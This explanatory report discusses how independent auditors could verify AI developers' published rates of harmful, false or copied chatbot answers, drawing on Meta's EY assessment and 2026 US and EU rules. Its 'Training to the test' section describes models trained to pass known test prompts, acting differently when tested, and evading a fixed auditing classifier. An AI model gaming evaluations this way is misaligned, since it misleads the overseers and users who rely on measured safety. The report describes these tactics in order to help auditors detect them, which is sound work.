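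Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason to withhold details about how to speed up AI research, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold the number of responses in a sample or how often a grader agrees with clinicians. A developer could publish most of what readers need to interpret a harm rate without helping its competitors build better models.

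In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo partly answers Cotra by recommending that developers state specific safety claims and that assessors try to verify or falsify each one. The four claims about subversion at OpenAI follow this pattern. The approach suits a reported rate even better, as long as the developer has published the definition and the denominator.

Under the publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that OpenAI had quietly narrowed the definition of a failure, Apollo would need the company's attestation or other evidence. If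 OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

Some assessors argue that deep access is worth these restrictions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise while the company is developing it and using it internally. The risk may also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't test through the API.

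Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that in the pilots they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details.

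## What an independent check of a rate requires

To check how often a chatbot gives ordinary users bad answers, an auditor would need different records from those that the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use, and would have to do a lot of careful counting. For example, a developer might report that 0.02% of its chatbot's conversations contain dangerous medical advice, and agree to let an auditor check the figure.

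### Before anyone reads a conversation

The auditor should first ask the developer to state the claim in full. "0.02% of conversations" could refer to a week or a year, to one model or several, and to everything the model wrote or only what got past a filter. A claim specific enough to check might be that, of the 10 million conversations consumers had with version 3 of the chatbot in March, 0.02% included at least one answer that would probably injure a person who followed it. The developer and the auditor should also agree before the count on how to classify some borderline examples, such as too high a dose of a mostly harmless vitamin, because afterwards they will know how each decision changes the rate.

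The developer then lists every conversation that the claim covers. The list needs only each conversation's identification number, date and model version, so the auditor can examine it without reading anything private. The auditor compares the number of conversations listed with a total that the developer keeps for another purpose, such as the number its servers handled. If the servers handled 12 million and the list has 10 million, the developer has to explain why 2 million are missing.

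Some of the missing 2 million conversations may be unrecoverable because users deleted them, but the auditor can still calculate how much they could affect the rate. If the other 10 million contain 2,000 bad conversations and the missing ones contain none, the rate for all 12 million is 0.017%. If the missing ones are ten times as likely to be bad, it is 0.05%. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Here, that might mean publishing the 0.05% rate.

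The auditor, not the developer, should then pick a random sample from the list. If a developer drew five samples, each expected to contain about ten bad conversations, and handed over the one with the fewest, that sample would typically contain about six. The auditor should also keep a copy of the list, so that nobody can swap one conversation for another without being detected. The news publishers suing OpenAI complain of more than a million such substitutions.

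### Grading without knowing the answer

At least two people should grade each conversation separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. None of them should know what rate the developer reported or whether a program has already flagged the conversation. Graders who know that a conversation wasn't flagged will expect to find nothing wrong with it and may read it less carefully.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists ways to avoid biased labels, including blind grading and reporting how often graders agree. Agreement isn't enough, because two graders can share a misconception. A few specialists should regrade several hundred of the conversations, including some that both graders passed. The auditor can then correct the rate for the graders' mistakes, using the same formula as for ChatGPT users in distress.

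### Finding rare failures

People can't read 10 million conversations, but a classifier can screen them all, and people can then read one random sample of the conversations it flags and another of those it doesn't. This is better than reading a single random sample of 4,000 from the whole set, which would contain no bad conversations about 45% of the time if the true rate were 0.02%.

Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 conversations. The graders read a random 1,000 of them and find that 200 are bad, which implies that about 2,000 of the flagged conversations are bad, give or take about 250 for chance. They also read a random 3,000 of the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 10,000, could still be bad. The total could therefore be from about 2,000 to 12,000, a rate of 0.02% to 0.12%.

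Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. If the graders read every flagged conversation, they would remove the smaller uncertainty of 250 either way, but the top of the range would still be about 0.12%. Reading more unflagged conversations lowers the top considerably but takes more of the graders' time. The table assumes that they continue to find nothing bad in the unflagged conversations and that two graders each spend three minutes on every conversation.

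| Unflagged conversations read | Most bad ones the classifier could have missed | Top of the range for the overall rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 0.12% | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 hours |
| 120,000 | 250 | 0.023% | 12,000 hours |

Each of the 3,000 conversations in the sample stands for 3,330 unflagged ones, so a single bad one would raise the estimate from 2,000 bad conversations to about 5,300, and the rate from 0.02% to 0.053%. Because one grading mistake could more than double the published figure, specialists should recheck every conversation in the unflagged sample that is graded as bad.

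A slower, more accurate model could do much of the reading. Suppose it screens 300,000 unflagged conversations, people check whatever it marks, and they confirm nothing bad. If the model catches 80% of the bad conversations that the classifier missed, the classifier could have missed at most about 125. If the model catches only 8% of them, the limit is about 1,250. The model may well make the same mistakes as the classifier, so the auditor should test it on bad conversations that the classifier missed.

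Word-for-word copying is easier to audit, because a program can compare every conversation with the original texts and reliably find exact matches. Auditors then need to check the unflagged conversations only for near-copies.

The auditor should publish the range along with the counts behind it, the definition used, the model version, the dates, the share of records missing and how often the graders disagreed. If the auditor read only 3,000 unflagged conversations, the developer's 0.02% would be possible but unconfirmed, because the true rate could be six times as high.

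### What each form of access allows

Few outsiders can get a list of every conversation. The table shows which of the three kinds of check an auditor could carry out with more limited access, and which with access to the records.

| Access | Repeat the calculation | Measure again | Challenge the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app or API | No | Only on the auditor's own prompts | Yes, if the developer has published it |
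| The developer's fixed test set | Only with the original answers and grades | Yes, for the test but not for ordinary use | Yes, and the auditor can look for bad prompts |
| Secure room with real conversations | Yes | Yes, if the auditor draws the sample | Yes, using real borderline cases |
| Auditor's program run on the developer's records | Yes | Yes, if a program can do the grading | Partly, by counting under several definitions |

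Auditors can read conversations in a secure room, either at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors, and take away only their results. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a separate team studies the other side's confidential records. This is probably the best option for conversations about medical advice or suicide, where someone has to read the conversation to judge the answer. But it exposes the most private material to strangers, even if the developer removes names first. Removing too much also causes problems, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions showed.

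When the auditor's program runs on the developer's records, the developer needs to release only totals. An auditor could count copied passages of at least 25 words and then of at least 60 to see how much the minimum length affects the result, but couldn't read the passages to see which were stock phrases. Even totals can reveal something about individuals, so some systems add random noise to them. Noise of about ten in either direction hardly matters to a count of 2,000, but it would make a count of 24 unreliable, and 24 is the number of copied news passages that OpenAI's expert found.

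The auditor also needs to know that the developer ran the right program on the right records. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that protects the data and programs inside it even from the machine's owner. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with the software framework PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in production, so a secure room seems more practical for now.

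### Training to the test

A fixed test becomes less useful once developers know its contents, because they can train a model on the same prompts. The model may then pass the test but fail on slightly different questions. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that partly avoids this by keeping one set of prompts hidden and releasing another for practice. It grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on 12 hazards, including hate, self-harm and bad medical advice. If a model did much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, this would raise the suspicion that it had been trained on them.

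Like other tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the benchmark is useful for comparing systems but not for checking rates in ordinary use. It also leaves out conversations longer than a single question and answer.

A developer that watches an outside test can learn the prompts even if nobody publishes them. The European Commission's code therefore bars developers from storing or analyzing outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the wider difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

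Sampling past conversations is much harder to game, because the model has already given its answers. But if an auditor uses the same classifier every year, a developer could train its next model to avoid whatever that classifier flags. Some failures would then go unflagged, and the measured rate would fall further than the true one. The auditor should keep the classifier private, or at least change it from time to time.

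### What Ernst & Young certified at Meta

Social media companies faced similar questions earlier. Meta publishes quarterly estimates of how much content on Facebook and Instagram breaks its rules. In August 2020 it promised an outside assessment of these figures, and it later chose the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to do it. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang writes that Meta wanted the assessment because "no company should grade its own homework".

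Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that showed something against its rules. For the last quarter of 2021, it put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.02% to 0.03%. For rarer kinds of content, such as terrorist propaganda, it reported only an upper bound, "at most 0.05%". An upper bound is a sensible way to report a rare failure, and a random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support this one.

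EY recalculated figures and examined Meta's procedures. Its opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), was that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that its calculation of the figures was "fairly stated, in all material respects". One of the controls EY assessed, according to Meta's *Assessment Scope* (2022), required Meta to compute each figure at least twice, by separate methods, and investigate any difference above 0.1%. A rule like that might well have caught the data-entry mistake in OpenAI's forecasting paper.

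EY confirmed Meta's calculation but did not measure the rate again. It gave no opinion on Meta's rules, or on whether Meta had identified and labeled violations correctly. If Meta's reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in their samples, the true prevalence would have been about 0.05% instead of 0.025%, and EY's opinion would still have been correct. EY also warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

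Meta describes a decent method for labeling. It takes random or stratified samples of views, has at least two people review each item, and brings in a third when they disagree. The samples come from parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. But this description is in an appendix that EY didn't examine, so readers have to rely on Meta's own account.

A correct calculation can establish little, as another of Meta's figures shows. Meta said that, of the hate speech it acted on, it found 95.9% before any user reported it. The denominator contains only content that Meta acted on, so the figure would be the same even if Meta had missed ten million other hateful posts.

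EY's opinion has gaps because its assignment was narrower than the question most readers would ask, which is how much hate speech people see. Lack of access wasn't the cause. According to Sarang, EY had full access to the necessary data and documents and could talk to dozens of employees. An AI developer could arrange an equally narrow assessment and truthfully announce that a major accounting firm had found its hallucination rate fairly stated.

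The work was also slow. According to the timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY tested the figures from October 2021 to March 2022, and Meta published the results in May 2022, 21 months after its promise. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times in the year after it released GPT-5, so an equally slow assessment could easily describe a model that few people still use. An auditor could save time by setting up the method once and repeating it for each new model.

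### Audit levels and what they cost

An opinion like EY's is less misleading when readers know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. Their cost estimates are rough. Brundage directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor could do | Estimated cost |
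|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test one system through the API, mostly trusting what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Rerun some of the company's tests and catch cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Examine any system or decision and catch most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Detect deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

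Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third was very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

These are audits of systems and whole companies, so checking one rate should cost less. In the medical example, two graders reading 4,000 conversations each would need 400 hours in total, which would cost $60,000 assuming doctors are paid $150 an hour. Having them each read 30,000 unflagged conversations instead of 3,000 would raise the cost to about $465,000 but lower the top of the range from 0.12% to 0.03%. Setting up secure access would cost extra. Even the larger sum seems affordable for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

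An auditor at the second level still might not see the data this check requires. The list of typical access at that level includes samples of training and testing logs but doesn't specifically mention users' conversations. The auditor could rerun a hallucination test from a system card but might be unable to determine how often customers receive false answers. The plan does cover the right subjects, including errors that harm users and chatbots that facilitate self-harm.

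### What the rules require in December 2026

The European code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all concentrate on much larger dangers, and none of them requires anyone to verify a reported rate of false, copied or harmful answers in ordinary use.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the European code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test their models for "systemic" risks. They are excused if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so they don't include wrong dates or copied lyrics.

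Some of the code's terms would also work well for checking an ordinary rate. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, and they get suitable access, information and computing power. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and five graders could finish the 400 hours of reading in 10.

California's law relies mainly on disclosure. A developer's transparency report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. A California State Assembly analysis says these would have started only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits. Americans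 for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may catch only fairly egregious violations.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable, describing SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to disclose evidence and empowers government bodies to verify it. But it concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The state has started to build one. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). These laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but as StateScoop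 describes them, they don't oblige a developer to have its published rates checked.

New York enacted amendments to its RAISE Act in March 2026, which take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how involved outside evaluators were with each new model. The final law, like California's, does not require audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

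The act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The ban could cover a misleading figure for how often a model helps with biological weapons. It almost certainly doesn't cover a misleading hallucination rate, although consumer-protection laws like the one Texas used against Pieces could still apply.

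An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028 and cover the developer's compliance. An auditor might examine a reported rate if the developer's safety framework depends on it, for example by setting a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed, but would have little reason to examine other rates.

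The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636*, introduced in July 2026, comes closer to requiring a check of published claims. It would have an outside verifier report every year on whether a large developer's public statements about catastrophic risk are inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The developer would have to provide unredacted documents and couldn't make payment depend on the result. From 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation. The bill wouldn't cover statements about how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, copies an article or mishandles a conversation about suicide.
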